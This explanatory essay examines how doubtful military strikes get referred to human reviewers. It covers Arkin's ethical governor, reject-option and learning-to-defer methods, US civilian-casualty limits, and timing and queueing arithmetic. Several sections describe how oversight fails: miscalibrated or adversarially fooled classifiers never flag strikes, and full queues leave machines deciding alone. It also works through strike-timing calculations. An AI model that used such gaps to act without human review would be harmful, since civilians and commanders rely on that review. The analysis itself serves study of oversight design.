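# Referring Ambiguous Strikes to a Human: Civilian Casualties, Review Quality and Time Pressure

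## What human referral is and which judgments are referred

Human referral means passing an uncertain strike decision to a person. Armed forces use it when a weapon, a targeting program or a junior operator cannot determine whether a strike is lawful or would kill too many civilians. Referral can take so long that the target escapes. For example, a drone crew that has followed an enemy commander's car all morning may be unsure about the passengers and ask headquarters whether it may fire. While headquarters deliberates, the car nears a city where the crew will lose it. An approval can also become outdated. A staff may check the road around an enemy vehicle, find nobody near it and clear the strike before a school bus turns onto the road and drives into the blast radius.

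The reviewer is the person who has to decide, whatever their rank. A strike is ambiguous when it is unclear who the target is, how many civilians it would harm, or whether that harm would be excessive.

### Referral, approval and veto

A referral can run from a machine to its operator or from an operator to higher command. The machine is usually an autonomous weapon system. The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines one as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. States have not agreed on a definition. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, use nearly the same wording as a working definition. They add that the surroundings partly trigger the weapon, which matters for referral because the people who launch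 it may not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. The term was still disputed in July 2026, according to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The directive also contains the nearest thing in US policy to machine-to-operator referral. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time (Scharre, 2023). The clause takes effect when a weapon is about to exceed these constraints, but a weapon can be well within them and still face a doubtful target. Zając (2023), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, comes closer to referral by describing a weapon that "dials in" to a human commander, sends its forecast of civilian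 harm and waits for her judgment. He thinks this is the best arrangement wherever communications are good enough, but concedes that forces want autonomous weapons chiefly for places where communications are bad or the fighting is too fast.

A decision-support system, by contrast, finds, ranks or recommends targets, and a person then decides whether to strike. The referral that matters here is therefore often the one from that person to a superior. The directive exempts autonomous systems that are not themselves weapons, so its clause on operator input does not clearly apply to software that only recommends targets.

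Referral is easy to confuse with human approval of every strike, and with supervision in which the operator holds a veto. When a human must approve every strike, the weapon does not fire unless the operator answers. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not those targets are doubtful. Under a veto, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself, and it fires unless the operator steps in to stop it. With referral, most strikes go ahead without being referred and a few wait for a person's decision. The designers must decide separately what happens to those few if nobody replies.

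In 2021 a US colonel working on defences against drones said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorize the engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls him "simply wrong". The 2023 version of the policy likewise requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without specifying what form that judgment must take. American targeting doctrine may also be moving away from case-by-case approval. Bloomberg reporters who saw a revision approved in April 2026 wrote, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that it forecasts a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational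 decisions. If the doctrine's forecast is right, people will handle fewer strikes individually, and the system's selection of which strikes to bring to their attention will matter more.

### The rules behind the doubt

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel or suspend an attack under way if it turns out to break either of the other rules.

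Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions codifies these rules. The United States has not joined the protocol, but distinction and proportionality bind it as customary law, as Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). He adds that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable, good-faith assessment of what they knew or should have known at the time, rather than to be certain, so a mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful.

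### The parts of a proportionality judgment

Assessing proportionality requires several judgments. In a 2020 book on autonomous weapons, the legal scholar Amoroso divided them into an estimate of collateral damage, an assessment of military advantage and a finding on whether the damage would be excessive relative to that advantage. Zając adopts this division and argues that different people can make the judgments independently, and that a program can make one of them.

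A collateral damage estimate forecasts the civilian harm from using a given weapon on a given target at a given place and time. An analyst might need to know whether a 2,000-pound bomb on a bridge will bring down the inhabited building beside it. Staffs already use software for such questions, and Zając describes the work as "physics, not ethics". He notes that even authors who distrust autonomous weapons accept that a machine could get the basic estimate right. A fuller estimate is harder because it includes later deaths, which Zając insists on counting. If the strike on the bridge also cuts off a city's electricity, people will die of treatable conditions because their phones are dead and they cannot call an ambulance. He proposes that staff load a database of power plants, waterworks and hospitals into the weapon beforehand.

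The case for automating the estimate is much stronger for buildings than for traffic, because a database suits things that stay in place. Software can calculate the effects of a blast at a given distance, but a person or another system has to notice in time that a bus is within that distance.

Military advantage has no comparable unit. It consists of ground gained and enemy forces weakened, and its size depends on the plan. Kevin Coble, a US Army lawyer, gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025). An enemy tank on a hilltop next to civilian homes is holding up an attack by a battalion of about a thousand soldiers. Destroying the tank quickly would bring a large military advantage. If the same battalion were instead dug in around a town and a tank approached slowly, destroying that tank would bring less advantage,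 and the same number of civilian deaths, perhaps tolerable during the attack, might be excessive.

The people nearest the target often cannot make this assessment. A tank crew fires because it is afraid, or because a missile costs far less than the vehicle it destroys. According to Zając, soldiers at that level seldom know how one kill serves a larger operation, while senior commanders and their staffs do, or at least know better. The legal scholar Homayounnejad, on whom Zając relies, even advises small-unit commanders against halting an attack on their own judgment unless the civilian harm is extreme, because nobody has briefed them on the target's value. The case for referral to higher command is clearest here, because senior commanders have the missing information, though referral may also take the decision away from the person with the best view of the road.

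Rank brings no comparable knowledge of what counts as excessive. Suppose that an attack will kill three enemy soldiers and two civilians. Zając thinks that this might be acceptable in fierce urban fighting and much less so in most other settings, and no formula converts military advantage and civilian harm into a common unit. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has proposed weighing soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one, but that helps only in the rare case where an attacker can count the soldiers a strike would save. J. D. Wright grades both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial and compares the grades, but "moderate" is still vague. Most reasonable people would call a hundred civilian deaths excessive for destroying one tank, and in most circumstances would not call a single death excessive, but they disagree about the numbers in between.

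A superior who rules on excessiveness thus brings authority and perhaps some distance from the fight, but may not be impartial. Zając cites evidence that commanders overrate the advantage of the moves they favour and value their own troops above foreign civilians. Decisions on strikes with very high expected harm can go up to a defence minister or a president, whose biases Zając expects to be different but no smaller.

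Zając and Trumbull give different kinds of reasons for keeping software out of these two judgments. Zając argues that weighing civilian harm against advantage takes a detailed understanding of the social and moral world, which software below human-level intelligence lacks. He was describing machines as he saw them in 2023, and better ones could weaken his argument. Trumbull, in his Lieber Institute article, argues that the legal duties fall on human beings, who cannot delegate them to machines, however good the software becomes. Neither argument requires the human to judge at the last moment. Zając himself proposes that commanders decide hours ahead and send the weapon out with a limit on civilian harm.

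### Three kinds of doubt

Doubt about what a target is falls under the principle of distinction. Trumbull imagines a drone that circles over an area until it detects an armoured vehicle and then dives into it. In testing, it recognizes armoured vehicles with 99 percent accuracy, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. This danger differs from that of a bus driving up to a genuine target. A reviewer can help by supplying more information, such as a view from another angle or the fact that the object is in a school car park. A reviewer who has only the same ambiguous image can do little more than guess. For a bridge or a phone tower, the missing information may be whether the enemy still relies on it, because it can stop being a lawful target when the enemy no longer does.

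The amount of harm can be in doubt even when the target is not. Trumbull's example is a weapon that searches for tanks for 24 hours over a hundred square miles. It may find one in an open field or in a city street, and the commander cannot know which at launch. Human review helps here if someone checks the street again, sees a bus, and reruns the estimate or holds fire until the bus has passed. This requires a current view of the street, because senior officers who study the image the staff used for its first estimate will see the same empty road.

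A commander can know all the relevant facts and still doubt whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Coble's Lieber Institute article gives an example that combines the two situations described at the outset. A special operations commander has approved a strike on a senior enemy leader while the leader drives through the countryside, using a drone and a specialized missile to limit the damage. Just before the strike, the leader stops and picks up a hitchhiker. Everybody knows who the target is and that the strike will probably kill or injure one civilian. The commander has to decide again, quickly, whether that harm is excessive, which only a value judgment can settle.

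Coble thinks the commander could lawfully go ahead if the leader is important enough, for instance because he is organizing the use of chemical weapons. The strike is also worth more now than later if this is the only chance to hit him or if he is about to launch an attack. A closing window therefore strengthens the case for firing while leaving less time to examine it. But "the only chance" is a prediction, usually made by people who have spent days trying to get the target, and a reviewer would do well to treat it as one. Coble adds that in a counter-insurgency, a civilian death can set back the whole campaign, and the commander may subtract that harm from the strike's advantage. A superior may know better than the crew how much weight to give it.

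In practice, an operator has several of these doubts at once. If the operator only asks for permission, the reviewer can't tell which doubt needs resolving and answers yes or no, when the operator may have needed someone to look at the road.

Boulanin and colleagues found states and experts divided over whether the law regulates only the effects of an attack, so that any mix of humans and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful, or also requires humans to make the evaluations. If only effects count, referral is justified only if it leads to fewer wrongful strikes. If the law requires human judgment, a person must decide even where software would do as well, but a reviewer who approves without looking or answers too late has hardly exercised judgment. On either view, it matters whether referral improves the outcome and when there is time for it.

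## How a strike gets flagged for referral

A person or a machine must flag a doubtful strike before anyone can review it. A machine can do this by comparing its confidence score for the target with a threshold. A military staff can compare the number of civilians it expects the strike to kill with a limit above which it must ask a superior. Both methods depend on an estimate, so an inaccurate one can let a bad strike go ahead without review.

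### The ethical governor

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype of the machine version, which they called an ethical governor. It sits between a drone's control program and its weapons. The control program proposes an attack, and the governor allows, modifies or blocks it. The US Army Research Office funded the project, but Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use it.

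The drone's sensors label each object they detect, for instance as a combatant or a noncombatant, and attach a certainty measure, λ (lambda). Before the mission, planners set a threshold, τ (tau), for each label. If λ is below τ, the drone holds fire and can manoeuvre or keep observing to increase certainty.

If λ is high enough, the governor checks the attack against a list of prohibitions and blocks it if it would breach even one. Some prohibitions come from the law of war and are stored in the machine permanently, while others come from the rules for the particular mission. In a simulated mission, the drone correctly identified enemy soldiers at a funeral, but the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The governor also checks for an obligation, which is a mission rule that requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.

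In the last step, the governor searches for a weapon and a release position, starting with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. Of the positions from which that weapon would work, it discards those that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected harm. It then checks that harm against a table, which allows more collateral damage for more important targets, ranked from 1 to 5. If the harm exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it holds fire.

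In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It stops searching once it finds a weapon with an acceptable release position, so it never checked whether one of the drone's smaller missiles would have spared the taxi as well.

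The governor notifies the planning software and warns the operator about the rule at stake when it blocks an attack, but it does not have to refer an attack that it allows. It could therefore allow an attack that kills the people in the taxi, without a referral, based on a table that Arkin's team had filled with hypothetical values. The design handles late arrivals better because it repeats its checks in every control cycle. The checks will include a school bus that drives up before the drone releases its weapon, if the sensors detect it.

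Arkin's team acknowledged making the major assumption that sensors can identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle and reliably quantify their own uncertainty. Neither simulation tested this, because the drone identified its targets correctly in both.

### Stopping the machine and overruling it

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes a companion program called the responsibility advisor. Before a mission, the operator must read and tick off every obligation that authorizes lethal force, then type their own name to accept responsibility. During the mission, the operator can override the governor in two ways.

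One override stops an attack that the governor has allowed. A single operator can use it instantly, without giving or reading an explanation, and Arkin compared it to a big red button. The other override makes the drone fire when the governor has blocked the attack. The program shows the operator each rule the attack would break and explains why, and the operator must acknowledge each one. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must then send coded authorizations, and the program reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin hoped that a message to military lawyers would discourage illegal attacks.

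The override to fire is the closest this design comes to human referral, because the machine stops, displays its reasons and waits for people to decide. But Arkin and colleagues advise against using it and suggest it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system can err only by holding fire. A drone whose certainty is just below the threshold could then only keep watching, even if the target was about to escape. The override would let two people authorize the strike, but they would have to work through a list of rules while the enemy commander's car approached the city.

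The team's feasibility experiment showed only that the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions to an experimenter posing as a new user. The team did not yet know whether the advisor makes operators more likely to obey the law.

### When asking is worth its cost

The governor needs a value for τ, but its design gives planners no method for choosing one. They can find a method in machine learning research on programs with a reject option, which can decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) reports that C. K. Chow was studying such programs by 1970. Chow's rule is to refer a case when the expected loss from the machine's error exceeds the loss from asking.

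*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule in its simplest form. Every wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and declining to answer carries a fixed penalty c, which is below 0.5. The program should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − c or less. If c is 0.1, for example, the program should answer only when that probability is above 90 percent.

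Some mistakes about a strike are worse than others. To account for this, the general rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) has the classifier calculate the expected loss from each possible answer and choose the answer with the lowest. If even that loss is higher than the loss from asking a human, the classifier declines to answer.

Suppose a program detects either an armoured vehicle or a school bus. As invented values, let firing on a bus be a loss of 100, letting an armoured vehicle go a loss of 10, and asking a reviewer a loss of 2 in delay and attention. If the probability of a bus is 5 percent, firing has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Asking a reviewer has a loss of only 2, so the program should refer the strike.

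| Probability that it is a bus | Expected cost of firing | Expected cost of holding fire | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | Fire |
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | Refer |
| 90% | 90 | 1 | 2 | Hold fire |

With these costs, the program refers every vehicle whose probability of being a bus is between 2 and 80 percent. In the governor's notation, τ is 98 percent.

The penalty for asking can also vary from case to case, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows. If the vehicle is about to disappear into a city, asking might carry a penalty of 6 instead of 2, because the target may be gone before the reviewer answers. At a 5 percent probability of a bus, the expected penalty for firing is still 5, which is now the lowest. The program therefore fires where it would earlier have asked, even though the vehicle is no easier to identify. A designer could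 prevent this by raising the penalty for hitting a bus to 1,000, so that asking again has the lowest penalty. But nobody can measure the right penalty, and whoever chooses it has already made part of the value judgment that referral was supposed to leave to the human reviewer.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a program to decline to classify an image. The image may be ambiguous, because it could belong to either of two categories and the sensor has not recorded what would tell them apart. More training images will not help, but a reviewer with another source of information might. Or the image may be novel, meaning unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a sensor is broken or an enemy has altered the object. A threshold on certainty suits ambiguous images, but novel ones call for a check on how closely they resemble the training data, because programs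 often misclassify images that are very different from it.

### Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes

Chow's rule sets a penalty for asking a reviewer but ignores whether the reviewer will be right. A newer method, learning to defer, accounts for the reviewer's accuracy. As *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes it, the program estimates the probability that its own best answer is correct and the probability that the human expert will be correct about the same case. It hands the case over if the expert's probability is at least as high. If a program is 90 percent sure about a blurred vehicle and reviewers are right about such images 80 percent of the time, under this method it should keep the decision, however small the penalty for asking.

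The program learns when to defer to the expert from past cases that include the input, the expert's answer and the true answer. Training adds "defer" to the possible answers and makes the program more likely to choose it on the kinds of case that the expert got right.

Earlier versions mostly assumed that the expert is equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Their program learns how an expert's accuracy varies over a session and also uses the expert's recent record. They tested it on small photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy was modeled on that of three real annotators. The program was right 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more often than a version that ignored time. When they replayed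 the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, although the smallest was within the margin of error. The program also did better on chest X-rays, but for that test the researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

A targeting system that worked this way would refer fewer strikes towards the end of a long shift. That might reduce errors, but Mou and colleagues warn that it also reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the program is wrong. They say the method needs to be validated with real professionals before any high-stakes use.

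A program can also select which expert to consult. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a program with three experts, each knowledgeable about different kinds of picture, and a small penalty for every consultation. The program learned to send pictures to the more suitable experts. Similarly, a targeting system that recorded the kind of doubt could send questions about the road to the drone crew and questions about the target's value to headquarters.

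All these methods must be trained on cases where the correct answer is known. Investigators can sometimes establish whether a burnt-out vehicle was a bus, but not whether two civilian deaths were excessive in the same way, because reasonable commanders disagree about that. Learning to defer could therefore help decide which doubtful identifications to refer, but it offers little help in judging whether civilian deaths are excessive.

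### Casualty estimates as a trigger

In the US armed forces, whether an operator refers a strike to higher command has often depended on a collateral damage estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) set out how staffs should make these estimates and manage the list of places they must not strike. Planners compare the likely effects of different weapons and recommend ways to reduce the harm. They still learn to do this in a course whose syllabus (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) includes a casualty estimation worksheet and reference tables of the radius within which each weapon can cause collateral damage.

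For years, commanders compared the estimate with the non-combatant casualty value (NCV), the number of expected civilian deaths above which they had to ask a higher authority for approval. Depending on the number, the request could go to the commander of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or even the president. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* quotes an official report on a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, that gave the limit as "NCV = 0", which meant that a commander who expected even one civilian death had to ask for approval.

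The idea grew out of a strike that was forbidden on the first day of the war in Afghanistan, in October 2001. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to his car in Kandahar. A military lawyer at headquarters in Florida forbade the strike because four people near Omar might have been civilians. Gersten's team was convinced that they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away. Central Command, which ran the war, then held a conference to agree on limits in advance. If the limit was 6 and four people were near the target, a commander could fire without another argument with the lawyers. By Gersten's account, the limit was meant to prevent referrals as well as to trigger them.

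The limit was 30 civilian deaths in the Iraq invasion of 2003. Later it varied with the target. Gersten recalled a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander. Officials told Military Times (2016) that the limit similarly varied in the war against Islamic State, based on the target's value and location.

In 2018 the Pentagon removed the NCV from its doctrine. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the Pentagon had not found the values "to be either effective or useful". Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting chief who advises the Dutch group PAX, said that civilian harm mitigation had replaced it, a cycle that runs from training and planning through tracking and investigating casualties to making amends. Garlasco told The Intercept (2022) that the Pentagon's 2022 action plan gave the department its first common standard for civilian harm. But the cycle he outlined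 has no casualty number at which a strike must go to a superior, so more depends on whether commanders recognize their own doubts.

Supporters of numerical limits see this as a loss. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called the NCV a "forcing mechanism" because it made commanders discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable before entering a new theatre of war. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued that people who fight from the air are too far from the population to understand the harm they cause and need an outside check. He also believed that lower limits led to fewer civilian deaths, a claim that depends on evidence about approval rules in several wars.

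The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey objects to the number itself. The law requires commanders to judge proportionality case by case, and in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) she argues that a fixed benchmark can reduce this judgment to a calculation that they approve without scrutiny. She also warns of anchoring, in which a commander stays close to the first figure even after new information suggests a different one, and she thinks such numbers encourage people to see civilians as data points.

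Her criticism is strongest when commanders treat the limit as permission. Gersten's account suggests that some were meant to, since the discussion was over if the limit was 6 and the estimate was 4. Yet four deaths could easily be excessive if the target is a single low-ranking fighter. The criticism is weaker if the limit only adds a second opinion and commanders also judge every strike below it. Even then, the limit addresses only one kind of doubt. If staff wrongly believe that everybody in a house is a fighter, they will expect no civilian deaths, and the strike will not be referred even with an NCV of zero.

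### Errors that nobody refers

A system that is confident in a wrong answer will not refer the strike to a human. Chow's rule assumes that the program's probabilities are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when those probabilities contained significant errors. Fumera and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for different categories.

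A program is miscalibrated if the certainty it reports does not match how often it is right, and a change of surroundings is enough to cause this. Charles Trumbull's imaginary drone recognizes 99 percent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Suppose it reports 99 percent certainty each time. In an area with 100 armoured vehicles and 10 buses, it will identify about 99 armoured vehicles correctly and mistake one bus for an armoured vehicle, so the reported certainty is accurate. In an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, it will identify about 10 of each as armoured vehicles. About half of its identifications are now wrong, but it still reports 99 percent certainty. Because this is above the 98 percent threshold in the worked case, it will attack the misidentified buses without referring the strikes to a human.

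An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes experiments in which researchers slightly altered pictures of school buses and an image classifier labelled them as ostriches. A person would not make this mistake, so the article recommends human control as a fail-safe. But if human control takes the form of referral, it works only when the system flags the strike. If the classifier is as confident in the wrong label as it is when it identifies an ordinary bus, a confidence threshold will not flag the picture. A check for novelty might catch it. So would a rule that a person must look at every target, but that is human approval rather than referral.

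Casualty estimates can fail in the same way. Garlasco said that when he worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the models used old census figures. Staff who rely on such figures may treat a district as empty when thousands of people now live there. Estimates can also lack current information. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and Central Command had received conflicting information before the strike about whether the risk to civilians was high. The general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. A limit on expected deaths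 could not have flagged this strike for referral, because the estimate left those people out.

Such errors can last because nobody checks the cases that go ahead. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in language models that pass some questions to human experts. The system learns whether an answer was right only if it refers the question. If it overestimates the accuracy of one type of answer early on, it stops referring that type and never gets the reviews that would correct the estimate. The paper's remedy is to treat each type of answer as unreliable until enough expert reviews have shown otherwise, so the system refers more questions at the start.

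Military estimates have a similar gap. Garlasco told Defense Daily that the Pentagon stopped ground investigations in 2015 and never compares predicted deaths with actual ones. The Pentagon replied that it regularly updates its method, but that isolating how well a particular tool reduces casualties was generally impractical. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said that predicted and actual harm differ. Defense Daily reported that recalibration could correct the model if it underestimates deaths, and that a better model would give commanders more freedom to act if the current one overestimates them. A force could also send a random sample of its confident cases to reviewers to find out how often the confidence is justified.

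### Too many referrals

A more cautious threshold is the obvious protection against confident errors, but it can overwhelm the reviewer with referrals. In the worked case, a designer who gave almost no weight to the reviewer's time might set the penalty for asking at 0.1 instead of 2. The program would then refer every vehicle with a probability of being a bus between 0.1 percent and 99 percent, which could be nearly all the vehicles in a busy area.

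When referrals wait in a queue, each one delays those behind it. Saketos and colleagues' system takes this delay into account, so it generally needs a stronger reason to refer a question when the queue is long. In tests on medical exam questions, it performed better than a version that ignored the queue whenever the experts fell behind, but not when they kept up. The researchers assumed that the experts always answer correctly, which is generous to any reviewer with a long backlog. Once the queue is full, the system has to accept the machine's answer. In a weapon, the same rule would leave the machine to decide alone during the heaviest fighting, unless its designers made it hold fire.

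Reviewers who receive too many requests may also stop examining them. Gersten, who helped to run the air war against Islamic State in 2015 and 2016, recalled that his superior, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, eventually told him to call Central Command instead. When he woke its commander, General Lloyd Austin, to ask for a limit of 15, Austin told him to do as he saw best, "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's memory, and he may have asked only when his case was strong. But if commanders always say yes, referral prevents no wrongful strikes and gives targets time to escape. From autumn 2015 the Pentagon gave MacFarland more authority to approve strikes that could kill civilians. Such requests had previously gone to Central Command, and Military Times noted that fleeting targets could get away while officers sought approval from above.

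## How long a referral takes and how long the situation allows

A referral helps only if the answer arrives within the engagement window, the period when the weapon can still hit the target and the facts behind the assessment still hold. This window can last minutes or days. In Kabul in 2021, a US missile hit a suspected car bomb two minutes after it parked. In Afghanistan in May 1999, informants reported on Osama bin Laden's whereabouts for five days and nights, but officials in Washington decided not to fire.

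### Where the time goes

A referral starts when an operator prepares the case, which means describing the doubt and attaching the picture or the collateral damage estimate. The operator sends it, and it waits until a reviewer is free. The reviewer has to understand the situation, decide and send the answer back. If the answer is yes, the weapon still has to fly to the target. The time from doubt to impact is the sum of seven delays:

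*preparing + sending + waiting + understanding + deciding + replying + flight*

US doctrine for dynamic strikes divides the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The target step includes approval, and so most of the referral. A commander who knows only that this step took ten minutes can't tell whether the reviewer spent that time considering the strike or was busy with another one.

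The sum is an upper limit, because some of the work can overlap or be done in advance. A crew can fly into firing position while the reviewer studies the video, and staff can prepare the estimate for a building hours before anyone wants to strike it.

A reviewer's understanding is harder to speed up. If a crew has followed a car all morning, a reviewer who joins at noon has not seen where each passenger got in. The problem is worse if the reviewer and the crew cannot look at the same video. In *Above the law*, the legal scholar Krebs (2023) describes how a US gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people. The aircraft's electronics had failed, so it could not transmit video or exchange electronic messages. When the crew asked which building was the target, the reply described a walled compound with an arch-shaped gate. The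 crew saw a gate with a covered overhang at the hospital and decided it was the target. The spoken description was quick to send, but nobody at the other end could see that the crew was looking at the wrong compound.

An operator also needs some minimum amount of time to make a real decision. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to the international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little, if any, judgment. A designer can cut the time for a decision to a second, but would lose much of the human judgment that the referral was meant to provide.

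### The bus

A faster answer isn't always safer. Suppose a crew wants to hit an enemy vehicle parked beside a straight road. The blast radius is 60 metres and the missile flies for 25 seconds. A school bus is 500 metres away and will drive straight past the target at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour.

At its current speed, the bus enters the blast radius after 440 metres, or 31.4 seconds, and leaves it after 560 metres, or 40 seconds, so it is in danger for less than nine seconds. Whether the missile arrives during those seconds depends on how long the referral takes.

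| Length of referral | Missile hits after | Position of the bus | Inside the blast radius? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 s | 150 m before the target | No |
| 10 s | 35 s | 10 m before the target | Yes |
| 20 s | 45 s | 130 m past the target | No |

The strike misses the bus if the crew fires at once or waits 20 seconds for an answer. If the crew gets its answer in 10 seconds and fires immediately, the strike hits the bus almost as directly as possible. The reviewer may have judged well from a picture that showed an empty road around the target, but that picture is 35 seconds old by the time of impact.

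An approval is therefore valid only for certain intervals. In this case the crew may release the missile only within the first 6.4 seconds or after 15 seconds. If an answer arrives at 10 seconds, the crew can still use it by holding fire for 5 more. This works only if somebody knows about the bus and the reviewer says when the crew may fire as well as whether it may.

The interval is only as accurate as the forecast of the bus's movement. If the bus's speed could be anything from 12 to 16 metres per second, it might enter the blast radius as early as 27.5 seconds or leave it as late as 46.7. The crew could then release safely only in the first 2.5 seconds or after 21.7, and the 20-second referral in the table would no longer be safe. If the bus stops beside the target to let a child off, a calculation made beforehand will not help. Fragments can also kill people beyond the blast radius.

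If nobody has seen a bus, the same arithmetic gives the length of road that must be clear. A vehicle moving at 14 metres per second covers 350 metres while the missile is in the air. With the blast radius added, the crew needs 410 metres of empty road in each direction at the moment of release. If the crew last checked the road before a 10-second referral, they needed to have checked 550 metres each way. Before a two-minute referral, they needed to have checked about 2.1 kilometres each way. In a town, that distance would include many side streets and parked vehicles that could start moving.

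Looking again just before release brings the distance back down to 410 metres, however long the reviewer took. This takes little effort, but someone has to keep watching the road while someone else answers the legal question. It cannot remove the last 25 seconds, when the only protection left is to steer the missile away or abort it.

### The fleeing car

When a target is about to escape, the crew faces a deadline rather than an interval. Suppose that the enemy commander's car will reach cover in 60 seconds and the missile again needs 25 seconds to arrive. The crew has to complete the referral and release the missile within 35 seconds. If preparing the case takes 8 seconds, sending and replying take 2 each, and understanding and deciding take 18 together, the referral uses 30 seconds. That leaves 5 seconds to wait for a free reviewer. If the reviewer needs longer than that to finish a telephone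 call, the car will reach cover before the missile arrives.

Moving the aircraft closer can help more than hurrying the reviewer. Cutting the flight time from 25 seconds to 15 leaves 45 seconds for the referral and makes the reviewer's picture ten seconds more recent at impact.

The two problems can occur together. If the bus is approaching and the target will leave in 60 seconds, the crew can release the missile in the first 6.4 seconds or between 15 and 35 seconds. An immediate shot and a 20-second referral would both spare the bus. A system that recorded only the 35-second deadline would also allow a release between 6.4 and 15 seconds, which would endanger the bus.

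A target who runs somewhere more crowded can also invalidate the assessment. Krebs describes an Israeli strike on a Gaza beach in July 2014. Drone operators had identified several figures as fighters in what they believed was a fenced Hamas compound. All of them were children. The first missile killed one boy, and the others fled onto the public beach. The operators radioed that they were unsure where the compound ended and worried that firing outside it might endanger civilians. As far as Krebs could establish, nobody answered them before a second missile killed three more boys on the beach.

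### Waiting for a free reviewer

Five seconds of waiting is very little once several crews share a reviewer. Queueing theory gives a simple estimate of the wait. If referrals arrive at an average rate of λ per minute and the reviewer can handle μ per minute, the average time from a referral's arrival to its answer is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here λ is the rate at which referrals arrive, not the certainty measure in Arkin's ethical governor, and W is the average time a referral takes, including the review itself. If an average review takes 30 seconds, μ is 2 per minute. At 1.5 referrals a minute, W is 1/(2 − 1.5), or 2 minutes, of which the referral spends a minute and a half waiting. At 1.8 a minute, W is 1/0.2, or 5 minutes. At 2 a minute, the queue grows without limit, even though the average arrival rate only matches the reviewer's pace, because the reviewer can't make up the time spent idle during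 quiet spells.

Averages don't show how many answers arrive in time for a particular target. The same model gives the share of referrals that come back within the 35 seconds available for the fleeing car, under the best-case assumption that preparing the case and sending the messages take no time.

| Referrals per minute | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to an answer | Answered within 35 s |
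|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 min | 44% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 min | 25% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 min | 11% |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 min | 6% |

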